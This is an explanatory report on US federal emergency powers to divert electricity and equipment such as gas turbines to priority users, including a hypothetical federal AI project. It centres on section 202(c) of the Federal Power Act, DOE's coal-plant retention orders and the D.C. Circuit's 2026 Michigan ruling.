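# Emergency federal powers to direct electricity and energy equipment to priority users in the United States

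## How electricity is controlled in the United States, and what it means to divert it

In the United States, utilities and private companies run most of the electricity system under rules set by state and federal regulators. In wars and emergencies, federal law also lets officials order power plants to run, order grids to connect, and give chosen buyers priority for industrial equipment. Congress wrote most of these powers with armies, arms factories and blackouts in mind. The growth of artificial intelligence raises a newer question of whether the federal government can, in a shortage, take electricity or gas turbines from a private data center and give them to its own AI project.

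An electricity shortage is plausible. In July 2025 the Department of Energy projected that national demand would grow by 101 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, with data centers responsible for 50 GW of the growth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). In the department's low-supply scenario, the number of hours a year in which some demand goes unserved rose from 8.1 to 817. The department used this figure to show how much of the hoped-for AI load the grid could not take on, and did not expect grid operators to let the shortfall happen. Users that need at least 200 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW make one GW) also usually wait five years or more to be connected, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*, so a government AI project that started late would be behind private ones in line.

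### From the generator to the meter

A power plant feeds high-voltage transmission lines, which carry power over long distances to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. A local utility's wires then carry the power to a meter at the user's site. The largest data centers often skip the local wires and connect to the transmission system through their own substations. A grid operator, such as PJM in the Mid-Atlantic or MISO in the Midwest, oversees the system and keeps supply and demand equal across its region.

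The sale involves different parties. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), Justice Kagan described how a grid operator collects orders from utilities and offers from generators, then accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand. Every accepted generator receives the price of the highest accepted offer. If four plants offer power at $10, $20, $30 and $40 a unit and the first three can meet demand, all three receive $30. The utility buys the power at wholesale and resells it to the data center at retail. In 2016, seven operators ran such markets, covering about two-thirds of the country's load. Elsewhere, utilities mostly balance supply and demand themselves.

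The grid does not tie one plant's output to one user. Electricity that enters it "immediately becomes a part of a vast pool of energy", in a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court took from an earlier case. A data center may have a contract with a particular wind farm, but the contract only settles who pays whom. The current flows from all the plants at once, by every available path. The grid also stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce what users need at the moment they need it. Large batteries have loosened this constraint since 2016, but only for some hours at a time.

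Diverting electricity means reducing one load and using the freed generation to serve another load that the same lines can reach, because nobody can readdress electricity like a parcel.

A small invented case shows how much depends on the lines. Power plants in a western district can produce 800 MW. A private data center beside them draws 600 MW. One line runs east, with a safe limit of 300 MW, and at its far end a federal computing site wants 500 MW and has no power plant nearby. Leaving aside losses and other users, these are the results of cutting the private site by different amounts:

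| Private data center draws | Line carries east | Federal site receives | Generating capacity left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW | 0 MW |
| 500 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| 300 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 200 MW |
| 0 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 500 MW |

The first 100 MW that the private site gives up reach the federal site. Any deeper cut only idles power plants, so even a total shutdown leaves the federal site 200 MW short. If both sites were on the western side, a 300 MW cut would meet the federal need in full. The same principle applies to real grids, though they are more complicated because power divides among many parallel lines and the first line to reach its capacity limits the transfer.

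*The President and the Power Grid*, a law-review essay, recounts how factories filling war orders exhausted the power supply around Niagara Falls and Pittsburgh during the First World War. In 1919 the Secretary of War asked Colonel Charles Keller to study the shortages, and Keller found that other regions had idle power but no lines to carry it to the factories. The modern grid is far better connected, though gaps remain. The main Texas grid, which ERCOT operates, is normally separate from neighboring grids except for a few limited ties, so shutting down a data center near Dallas would do almost nothing for a federal site in Virginia.

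Cutting off a data center's grid supply frees less electricity if the data center has its own power plant. Morton (2026), in *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*, gives the example of a 1,000 MW load that sits beside 900 MW of generation and buys only 100 MW of firm service from the grid. Cutting off its grid supply frees 100 MW. Diverting the other 900 MW would require shutting down the computing and sending the plant's output to the grid, which works only if the plant's connection and the surrounding lines can carry that much.

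### Diverting equipment

Gas turbines, transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that isolate a circuit) differ from electricity because they are individual physical objects, so the government can identify the specific unit it wants.

How the government can get a turbine that a private buyer has ordered depends on whether it has been delivered. Before delivery, the buyer has a contract and a place in the manufacturer's schedule, and the government can get the turbine by having the manufacturer fill a federal order sooner. After delivery, the turbine is normally the buyer's property, so the government would have to buy or take it before moving it to a federal site. The Constitution requires compensation for a taking.

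Electricity and equipment also differ in timing. Cutting a load frees power within minutes, but only for as long as the cut lasts. A diverted turbine produces nothing until a crew has installed it and connected it to fuel and a load, which can take many months, but it may then run for decades. Authority over factory schedules is therefore of little use to an official facing a heat wave tomorrow, and an official planning a new federal campus needs more than the authority to cut someone's electricity for a weekend. If a turbine is already running at a private site, the government could seek either the machine or its output, and the output would nearly always be available sooner.

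### Who decides in normal times

In the early twentieth century, state and local agencies oversaw almost all of the electricity industry. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution barred states from regulating wholesale sales across state lines, and Congress filled that gap in 1935 with the Federal Power Act. Under the Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales, while states regulate retail sales. The U.S. Code also excludes generating plants and local distribution lines from FERC's jurisdiction, "except as specifically provided" elsewhere in the Act, and those exceptions are important for emergency powers.

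States also decide which power plants companies may build, expand or close. The D.C. Circuit stressed this in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a September ruling against a federal order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open.

A data center that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer, so a state commission has primary authority over the terms of its service, including when the utility may interrupt it. Federal rules can still affect how much power it uses. In the 2016 case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a FERC rule on demand response, the practice of paying users to cut consumption at peak times. The rule required grid operators to pay those users the same price as generators when doing so saved consumers money. Generators' representatives objected that FERC was interfering in retail sales. The majority disagreed because the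 rule governed only the wholesale market, regardless of its effects on the retail market.

Paying a data center to cut its power use is thus within ordinary federal authority, but forcing it to do so is much more doubtful. PJM proposed to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, and in October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission found that the curtailment scheme intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. The decision concerned FERC's ordinary powers and does not affect emergency law.

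Some data centers accept interruption by contract. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes new services that FERC has required PJM to offer to customers who can limit what they draw from the grid. Under one of these, an interim, non-firm service, the customer connects before the grid upgrades are complete and bears the risk of curtailment until then. A grid operator can curtail customers on those terms without emergency authority, so any plan to free up electricity would sensibly start with them.

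The rules for joining the grid are changing too. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing terms for large loads within 60 days or propose new ones. The orders left states free to choose and site power plants and to set retail terms, according to FERC language quoted by the American Action Forum. PJM has since proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Faster reviews would weaken the case for letting some projects skip the queue, though any new lines a project needs would still have to be built after its study.

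Grid operators and utilities, rather than FERC or state commissions, run the electricity system from hour to hour. Grid operators choose which plants run, and control-room staff at the utilities open and close the breakers. A federal order to divert electricity must be turned into an instruction that a grid operator or utility can carry out.

### Alerts and load shedding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, sets the procedure for a shortage. Its *Emergency Operations* standard, whose current version FERC approved in February 2024, defines three levels of Energy Emergency Alert. Only a reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area, may declare an alert, either on its own initiative or at the request of the balancing authority that is short of power. PJM and MISO fill both roles in their regions.

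At level 1, the operator has committed every available generator and is concerned about maintaining its required reserves. It has already cut most non-firm wholesale sales, which it never promised to maintain when the grid is under strain.

At level 2, the operator can no longer supply all the energy it expected to, but it still holds its minimum reserves. It carries out its emergency plan, which can include public appeals to save power, cuts to users who have agreed to interruption, and requests that government agencies start their own energy-saving programs. Before requesting level 3, the operator must have started every generator that can run in time and called on users under contract to reduce demand.

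At level 3, the operator cannot maintain its minimum reserves and is cutting off, or is about to cut off, firm load, meaning the users it has committed to serve without interruption. In MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022), this is the fifth and last step of a generation emergency, with rolling outages across a defined area. The coordinator can go straight to level 3 if conditions are bad enough. An alert does not by itself give the federal government any new power over users.

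Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some users to keep the rest of the grid running. Camacho notes in *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* that Winter Storm Uri in 2021 led to the largest controlled shedding of firm load in the country's history. Transmission operators plan the cuts, and local utilities carry out many of them, usually by switching off everyone on a circuit at once. A large data center with its own substation is easier to cut off individually than a house or a shop. It may also have backup generators that let it keep computing after the cut, for as long as its fuel lasts and its air permits allow.

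Under the NERC standard, planners must try to keep the cuts away from circuits that serve critical loads. NERC defines these as loads "essential to the reliability" of the bulk system, with special attention to natural gas facilities that feed power plants. State rules and utility practice commonly add hospitals and emergency services. A federal AI project gets no protection under the NERC standard for being federal or important to national security.

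Shedding also differs from diversion in its purpose. An operator who cuts 300 MW at level 3 does so because the system is 300 MW short, so the cut frees no power for other users. Switching on a new federal load at that moment would force the operator to cut someone else. Diversion in the strict sense requires deciding that one user should have power instead of another, and neither the alert levels nor the NERC standard includes a rule for deciding that.

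### The legal routes

The federal government might make such a decision under several powers. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections, generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity during a war or emergency. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President give chosen contracts priority through rated orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The government can also requisition goods, output or plant, which means taking them by compulsion and paying compensation, but only if a statute authorizes it. A separate section of the Federal Power Act covers attacks on the grid and other threats to its security. Presidents have also claimed inherent constitutional authority to act in a crisis without a statute, but the Supreme Court has set narrow limits on that claim.

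## What the Energy Secretary can order under section 202(c)

Congress enacted section 202(c) in 1935 and has not changed its central clause since. The text still gives the power to "the Commission", meaning the old Federal Power Commission, but Congress transferred it to the Energy Secretary in 1977, when it created the Department of Energy. The clause, as published on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, lists five measures and lets the Secretary order those that "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Department and its challengers disagree about what counts as an emergency, and the D.C. Circuit read the word narrowly in its Michigan ruling of September 2026. Once an emergency exists, the clause allows almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service.

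### Connect, generate, deliver, interchange, transmit

The Secretary can order temporary connections between facilities that do not normally exchange power. Between 2000 and 2024, the Department used this authority to connect the main Texas grid to neighboring regions for short periods. The Department's rules, in eCFR's *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981), require owners to disconnect and remove temporary facilities within 30 days after the emergency ends, unless the Department grants more time or approves a permanent connection for emergency use only. The statute does not require both sides of the connection to be utilities, so the government could argue that it covers connecting a federal computing site, though the site would lose that connection when the emergency ended.

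Section 202(b) gives FERC a slower version of the same power for use outside emergencies. FERC must first receive an application, notify the states and utilities concerned and offer a hearing. It cannot make a utility enlarge its power plants, or sell power if the sale would impair adequate service to its existing customers. Section 202(c) repeats none of these limits, which supports the argument that an emergency order may leave existing customers worse off.

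Most modern orders rest on the Secretary's authority to require the generation of electricity. The Secretary can require a power plant to run, to stand ready, or to run only in stated conditions. In 2005 the Department kept a plant in Alexandria, Virginia, open but required it to run only when one or both of the main lines serving downtown Washington were out of service. In 2017 it ordered an Oklahoma unit to supply only reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage. Both cases appear in Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and Sierra Club's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* (2026), which challenges a Florida order. In 2026 the Department also applied the authority to customers' backup generation.

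A plant that is out of service cannot follow an order to generate until it is repaired. On December 30, 2025, the Department of Energy ordered Unit 1 of the Craig coal plant in Colorado to stay available, but a valve failure had already shut it down, and it was not ready until January 20, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). The Congressional Research Service found no order on the Department's website that required a generator to reduce its output.

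An order to deliver electricity to a recipient comes closest to choosing who gets it. Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and Sierra Club note that in 1941 the Federal Power Commission specified how much power a utility had to deliver for a particular electric furnace in war manufacturing, and ordered extra energy for named aluminum plants. During the California crisis of 2000 and 2001, the Department of Energy required suppliers to sell to the state's grid operator.

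Interchange is the exchange of power between neighboring systems. Its potential varies by region. In Florida, utilities exchanged less than 5% of the state's generation in 2024. An order to transmit requires a line's owner to carry power, regardless of who owns it. In 2002 the Department ordered the use of the Cross-Sound Cable, a finished undersea line between Connecticut and New York that environmental permitting had kept out of service. In May 2025 it interpreted "transmit" more broadly when it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around transmission lines.

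Section 202(c) does not expressly authorize the Secretary to control consumption, cut off supply or allocate electricity, so a power to ration it among final users would have to be implied. The argument for implying that power is that an order to deliver electricity during a shortage already forces cuts elsewhere, and the statute lets the Secretary judge which measures to order.

The surrounding text favors a narrower reading. The clause refers to the "parties affected" agreeing on an "arrangement between them", which fits two utilities trading power much better than a data center losing its supply. Under the rules, an applicant must show that it cannot maintain adequate service to its firm customers without more power, and the proposed suppliers must explain how the order would affect their own firm customers. Section 202(g), added in 1978, requires utilities to plan for shortages in a way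 that treats everyone they serve "without undue prejudice or disadvantage".

An order for a utility to deliver power to a federal site therefore has a firmer basis than an order for a private data center to switch off. The utility would still have to decide which customers to cut off. An order that named the data center to be cut off would be new, because no entry in the Department of Energy's list, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), directs anyone to disconnect a customer.

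### Procedure and payment

The Department accepts requests from utilities and other owners or operators of electric facilities, state utility commissions, state energy agencies and governors. It can also act without a request. The statute allows it to act "with or without notice, hearing, or report".

The rules require an ordinary application to include 30 days of data on the applicant's load and power trades, a description of what it has done to save electricity and to buy more voluntarily, and a list of the sources it wants to draw on. Those sources have three calendar days to respond, but the Department need not wait for them and can act within hours. PJM applied on September 1, 2026, and received its order the same day.

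A federal AI project that owned no power plants or power lines would not be among the listed applicants. That would matter little because the Secretary could start the process without a request, as he has done to keep retiring plants open.

Opponents of an order must first ask the Department for a rehearing and can then go to a federal court of appeals. The process takes much longer than an order lasts. The first order for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan expired on August 21, 2025, according to Sidley's *Department of Energy Blocks Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Plant* (2025). The D.C. Circuit vacated it on September 11, 2026. Unless the Department or a court grants a stay, any win for a user who lost power under a 90-day order would probably come after the power was back.

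The statute lets the parties negotiate payment first. If they cannot agree, the Secretary may set just and reasonable terms in a supplemental order, including who pays whom. The required hearing can come after the original order takes effect, so a price dispute need not delay the delivery of electricity. Under its rules, the Department sets the conditions of service and refers rate disputes to FERC.

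Section 202(c) provides no federal money, so electricity customers pay most of the cost. In August 2025 FERC accepted tariff changes to recover the costs of the Campbell plant and of two units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania. In December it accepted a standing method for dividing such costs across the PJM region. Neither arrangement covers customers that lose power. A data center that lost power would have to argue that it was one of the "parties affected", and the statute's text leaves that unclear.

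### Ninety days at a time

Until Congress changed the law in 2015, a plant owner who obeyed an emergency order risked penalties for breaking a pollution permit. Now an act or omission necessary to comply with an order does not count as a violation of federal, state or local environmental law, and it cannot lead to civil or criminal liability or a citizen suit under those laws. The protection also covers voluntary compliance, and it still applies to past conduct if a court later sets the order aside.

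An order that may conflict with environmental law can require operation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and must respect environmental rules as far as practicable. It expires within 90 days, but the Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. For each renewal, the Secretary must consult the federal agency with the relevant environmental expertise and include the conditions it considers necessary, unless the Secretary explains publicly why a condition would defeat the order's purpose.

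For example, an agreement with Maryland limits the 397 MW Unit 4 of the state's Wagner plant to 438 hours a year on fuel oil, and PJM estimated in August 2026 that the unit had no hours left. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026), the renewal the Secretary signed in November allows PJM to exceed the limit only in listed circumstances, such as a declared or expected grid emergency, and requires it to report each such run on the next business day. The owner must still pay any emissions fees and buy any required allowances.

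The 90-day limit applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental law. The statute sets no maximum length for other orders. An order to carry power over an existing line, for example, might create no such conflict and could then last as long as the emergency. A House bill, the Energy Bills Relief Act, would apply the 90-day limit to all orders.

The legal protection in section 202(c) covers environmental law but not contracts. If a utility broke a supply agreement with a private data center to divert power on the Secretary's orders, it would have to rely on ordinary contract defenses against the data center's claim. The Department's rules add only that contractual difficulties alone will not stop the Department from issuing an order.

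### Who can be ordered

The statute does not list who must obey, but the Department of Energy's rules apply the power to any corporation, government agency, municipality or cooperative, or any association of these, that owns or operates generation, transmission or distribution facilities. The Department has sent orders to grid operators such as PJM and MISO, to utilities such as Duke Energy, and to plant owners such as TransAlta in Washington State. It often names both the grid operator and the plant's owner in the same order.

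A data center that only buys electricity does not fit the definition, but one with its own power plant might. The Department's 2026 backup-generation orders did not settle the question because they addressed grid operators and utilities instead of data centers.

ERCOT is mostly outside FERC's ordinary authority because its grid is separate, but section 202(c) makes no exception for it. The Department issued orders to ERCOT on January 24 and 25, 2026, both at ERCOT's request. Earlier Texas orders also answered requests, made during storms and heat, so these orders are weak evidence that the Secretary could compel ERCOT against its will. Section 202(d) lets companies outside FERC's jurisdiction make temporary emergency connections without coming under that jurisdiction, which gives Texas utilities one less reason to resist.

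Whether the Secretary can issue orders to city-owned utilities is disputed. On June 4, 2026, the Department ordered the Orlando Utilities Commission, a municipal utility, to keep Unit 1 of its Stanton coal plant available. Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and Sierra Club asked for a rehearing, arguing in part that the Secretary has no power over such a utility. They rely on section 201(f), which exempts the United States, states, their political subdivisions, and bodies wholly owned by any of them from this part of the Federal Power Act, except where a provision "makes specific reference thereto".

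Section 202(c) mentions no such bodies and is not on Congress's list of sections that apply despite the exclusion. Congress added a mention of municipalities to section 202(d) in 2015, in the same law that expanded 202(c), and could have added one to 202(c) as well. The groups also cite a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision that treated a "provision" as a single clause, so a reference elsewhere in section 202 would not be enough to make 202(c) apply to these bodies.

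The Department, however, has included municipalities and government agencies in its rules since 1981. An Oklahoma state agency requested the 2017 order, and the Orlando utility obtained two during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. But these voluntary requests do not show that the Secretary can impose an order on an unwilling city. The groups have the stronger textual argument. If courts accept it, the exclusion would also cover federally owned power agencies, because section 201(f) lists the United States first. To direct those agencies' electricity to an AI project, the government would then need authority from the laws that govern them.

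### From rare orders to dozens

Before 2025 the Department seldom used this power. Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and Sierra Club count 19 uses between 1977 and the end of 2024, excluding amendments and extensions, 13 of them in response to extreme weather. The orders were usually short. One covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heat wave in September 2023. The longest series identified by the Congressional Research Service kept two coal units at Yorktown, Virginia, available from June 2017 to March 2019, while a transmission project was under construction.

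The research service's table lists 16 events from 2000 through 2024 and 23 more from May 2025 to October 1, 2026. In April 2025, President Trump directed the Department to speed up its emergency orders and to use section 202(c), among other powers, to retain plants it considered critical.

The Department of Energy's list includes 68 orders and extensions between January 24 and November 13, 2026. One event can lead to many orders, and Winter Storm Fern alone accounted for 20.

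| What the Department ordered or allowed | Orders | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a retiring plant available | 21 | About 90 days |
| Run grid-connected units on call or past permit limits | 19 | 30 hours to 16 days; about 90 days for Wagner and Guam |
| Run backup generation | 11 | 3 to 7 days |
| Run grid-connected units and backup generation | 9 | 2 to 9 days |
| Run plants and maintain lines in Puerto Rico | 8 | About 90 days |

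Some orders do not fit their rows exactly. Of the 19 orders in the second row, 15 let units exceed permit or operating limits, while the list describes the other four only as dispatching specified units. The backup row includes an order for Lakeland, Florida, because the research service treats it as a backup-generation order, although the list does not use that term. The Department issued at least three more orders later in November, for Wagner, Eddystone and Stanton.

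The Department issued most of the weather orders at the recipient's request. It has used this power most aggressively in its plant-retention orders. Before 2025, it had delayed plant retirements three times, each time because a system operator or public body asked. In the recent cases, the grid operators do not appear to have asked, although PJM publicly supported the Eddystone order. Two of Craig's owners formally objected to the order for that plant.

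| Plant | Capacity | First order | Orders through November 2026 | Latest order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | 1,560 MW | May 23, 2025 | 7 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | 760 MW | May 30, 2025 | 7 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia 2, Washington | 730 MW | December 16, 2025 | 4 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | 847 MW | December 23, 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
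| Culley 2, Indiana | 103 MW | December 23, 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
| Craig 1, Colorado | 446 MW | December 30, 2025 | 4 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton 1, Florida | 465 MW | June 4, 2026 | 3 | February 2027 |

Together the seven plants have about 4.9 GW of capacity. Eddystone burns gas or oil, and nearly all the remaining capacity is coal. By February 12, 2027, the Campbell orders will have lasted as long as the Yorktown series. The capacities, except Stanton's, come from POWER. The latest Eddystone date comes from EconoTimes' *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (2026), and the third Stanton order was reported in Carroll's *U.S. DOE* (2026).

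*DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running* (Howland, 2026) reported that the Department justified the Stanton order partly by the need to serve data centers that companies might build in Florida, although the state was at "normal risk" for long-term supply. The Secretary thus treated private data centers as users who needed more power, and other customers may have to pay for it.

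### What the retained plants have cost

The Campbell coal plant has the best-documented costs. Its owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of compliance at $259 million through June 30, 2026, after $239 million in market revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). That is roughly $20 million a month. The company expects to seek $303 million for the period through September 30, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure* (2026), which cites the news site Electrek.

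Estimates for the other plants come mainly from groups that oppose the orders. The Environmental Defense Fund estimates that the Stanton orders cost ratepayers $25.6 million, according to Green (2026), in *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions*. In June 2026, the Sierra Club estimated the combined cost for the retained plants at about $550 million a year. Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, also found that some of the units had run when the grid was under strain and may have helped reliability, a benefit the cost figures exclude.

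The Michigan ruling makes it less certain who will ultimately pay these costs. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, describes cost recovery for the retained plants as unresolved. The Department has asked the court to reconsider and has meanwhile issued a seventh Campbell order, so the costs are still growing.

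## When a war or an emergency opens the section 202(c) power

The Energy Secretary can use section 202(c) while the United States is fighting a war, or once he has determined that there is an emergency. The emergency may be caused by a sudden increase in demand for electricity, by a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants, or by "other causes". The clause requires no such determination during a war, so on its face it gives the Secretary the power for as long as the war lasts.

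Lawyers can read the emergency clause broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, the clause's list defines an emergency, so a shortage of power plants is an emergency by itself. On the narrow reading, "emergency" keeps its ordinary meaning and the list only names possible causes, so a region that expects to run short of power plants in five years would have a cause but no emergency yet. The difference mattered little while the Department of Energy used section 202(c) mostly for storms and outages. It became decisive in May 2025, when the Secretary stopped a Michigan coal plant from closing.

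### How the Campbell plant stayed open

Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, on May 31, 2025. The company had spent several years planning the closure and arranging replacement power, according to the court's opinion, quoted in Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid*. It had also bought a 1,200 MW gas plant elsewhere in the state. Michigan's regulators and MISO had approved the closure.

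On May 23, eight days before the plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued order 202-25-3. It required MISO and Consumers Energy to "take all measures necessary" to keep the plant available, according to the request for rehearing published by Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law group. It also directed MISO to use economic dispatch, which means calling on the cheapest available plants first, to hold down the cost to ratepayers.

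The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) repeats the Department's finding that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency because of shortages of electricity and generating facilities, among other causes. The Department relied mainly on a NERC reliability assessment and a presentation on MISO's capacity auction, in which generators commit to being available in the coming year. NERC had warned of an "elevated risk of operating reserve shortfalls", meaning that the region might run low on the spare capacity it keeps for unexpected events.

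The Department gave further reasons in a document that Minnesota and Illinois attached to a later filing. Another 1,575 MW of gas and coal generation had retired since the summer of 2024, and the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan was still out of service. The Department also cited the need for more energy for data centers, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*.

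Environmental groups, Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel, the states of Minnesota and Illinois, and an association of state regulators in MISO's region asked the Department to reconsider. It did not answer by the deadline, which counts as a denial under the statute. The three states and the environmental groups took the case to the D.C. Circuit on July 24, 2025. The Department published its answer on September 8, more than two weeks after the order expired, and added a new justification, arguing that most regions would face unacceptable reliability risks within five years.

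By then a second order was in force. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), which defends that order, repeats nearly the same finding of shortage. Each new order also had to be challenged separately. By the sixth order, in August 2026, Nessel had filed five requests for rehearing and four petitions for review, according to News From The States.

### The arguments over "emergency"

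In its March 2026 brief, as quoted by Utility Dive, the Department relied first on the statute's text. It argued that the statute expressly includes a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of generating facilities, and that Congress left it to the Secretary to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond. The Department dismissed the challengers' proposed restrictions as "nonexistent limitations", according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*.

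There is also a practical case for acting early, because once a plant closes, its owner lets the staff go and stops maintaining the equipment. A Secretary who waits for the first blackout may have nothing left to order back into service. The Department added that wind and solar plants, whose output depends on the weather, were replacing plants that could run on demand. The challengers replied that the original retirement dates were set on the assumption of more oil and gas generation, even before counting new solar plants and batteries.

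The challengers read "emergency" to mean a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action. The Public Interest Organizations opposing the order for Florida's Stanton plant use the same definition and cite two older cases for it. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1970), the Eighth Circuit contrasted section 202(c) with section 202(b), which it thought suited a foreseeable crisis that did not need immediate action. In *Richmond Power and Light v. FERC* (1978), the D.C. Circuit described section 202(c) as aimed at temporary emergencies in which demand exceeds supply.

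The history of the clause also supports the challengers. According to Benesch, a 1935 Senate report said the clause was for "wartime shocks" and similar crises such as drought. The Department's 1981 rules define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity, and the Department explained at the time that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself", according to the Congressional Research Service. One passage in the rules favors the Department by accepting that a long shortage caused by poor planning can become an emergency. Even then, the utility must make firm arrangements to resolve the shortage so that the Department need not keep extending its order.

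The challengers also disputed the facts. One critic of the order told Inside Climate News that a smaller surplus mainly made MISO more likely to need its ordinary measures for tight conditions, and did not add much risk of blackouts. He compared the order to pulling the emergency brake for a red light the driver can already see ahead. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argued in a brief supporting the challengers that MISO's markets already secured enough capacity and encouraged new investment, and that section 202(c) did not let the Department displace those markets.

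Rives (2026) reported that at the May 15, 2026 hearing, the judges pressed both sides on how to define an emergency and what justifies federal intervention. One judge asked about a significant shortage that was still some way off but needed action now to avert it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026). The question was awkward for both sides because requiring an emergency to be sudden might force the Secretary to wait until he could no longer help, while counting any future shortage would let him act on almost any forecast. Three days after the hearing, the Department issued its fifth Campbell order, which extended the plant's operation to 444 days past its planned closure, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant* (2026).

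### The ruling of September 2026

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously set aside the first Campbell order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote the opinion, which Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judge Robert Wilkins joined, according to The Daily Beast's *Court Deals Trump Humiliating Blow Over ‘Energy Emergency’*. She called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop".

The court defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The Secretary therefore has to show that action is urgent and that the federal government must be the one to take it. To show that federal action is needed, he has to find that the state responsible for adequate supply "has not and will not timely take steps" to avert an unacceptable risk.

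The requirement about states came from the structure of the Federal Power Act, which leaves power plant planning to the states and gives the Department no part in it. Section 202 offers federal help in three steps. Section 202(a) encourages voluntary regional coordination, section 202(b) lets FERC order connections and sales after a request and a hearing, and section 202(c) comes last. If the Secretary could order a plant to run whenever he expected a shortage that ordinary planning or a section 202(b) request could solve, the Act's other limits would mean little.

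The court rejected the strictest version of the challengers' definition because it accepted that an emergency can be foreseeable and that the harm can be years away. The test is when action has to start. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that will risk a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. The Secretary could step in there if he had reason to believe that the state could not or would not act in time.

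Neither of the Department's justifications met this standard. For the summer of 2025, the Department had shown "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" without saying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen. The NERC assessment it cited had found adequate resources for peak demand, and the Department acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity. MISO, Michigan and FERC also had their own ways to deal with a shortfall. The five-year forecast was an even weaker justification, because states and regions routinely solve such problems through planning.

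The judges also worried that an order keeping a plant running outside the normal planning and market system could lower the price of capacity, giving companies less reason to build the new plants that would end the shortage.

The court set the order aside on this ground alone, without ruling on the challengers' other objections. The Campbell order required a plant to run, so the court did not decide whether the Secretary may choose which customers lose power. Under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret statutes without deferring to an agency, so the Department could not rely on its own definition of "emergency". But the Federal Power Act makes the Department's factual findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, so an order with specific evidence about one region and one period would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

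### What followed

On October 26, 2026, the Department asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had wrongly required deference to state actions (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request and said the ruling limited the Department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Michigan and the environmental groups answered that the Department had misread the decision (Mehta 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*).

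The court's test seems less restrictive than the Department feared. States get the first chance to act, but the Secretary can override a state that has failed to deal with an urgent risk. The Secretary must explain why the state's plan is inadequate, which is harder when the state has spent years reviewing a plant's closure.

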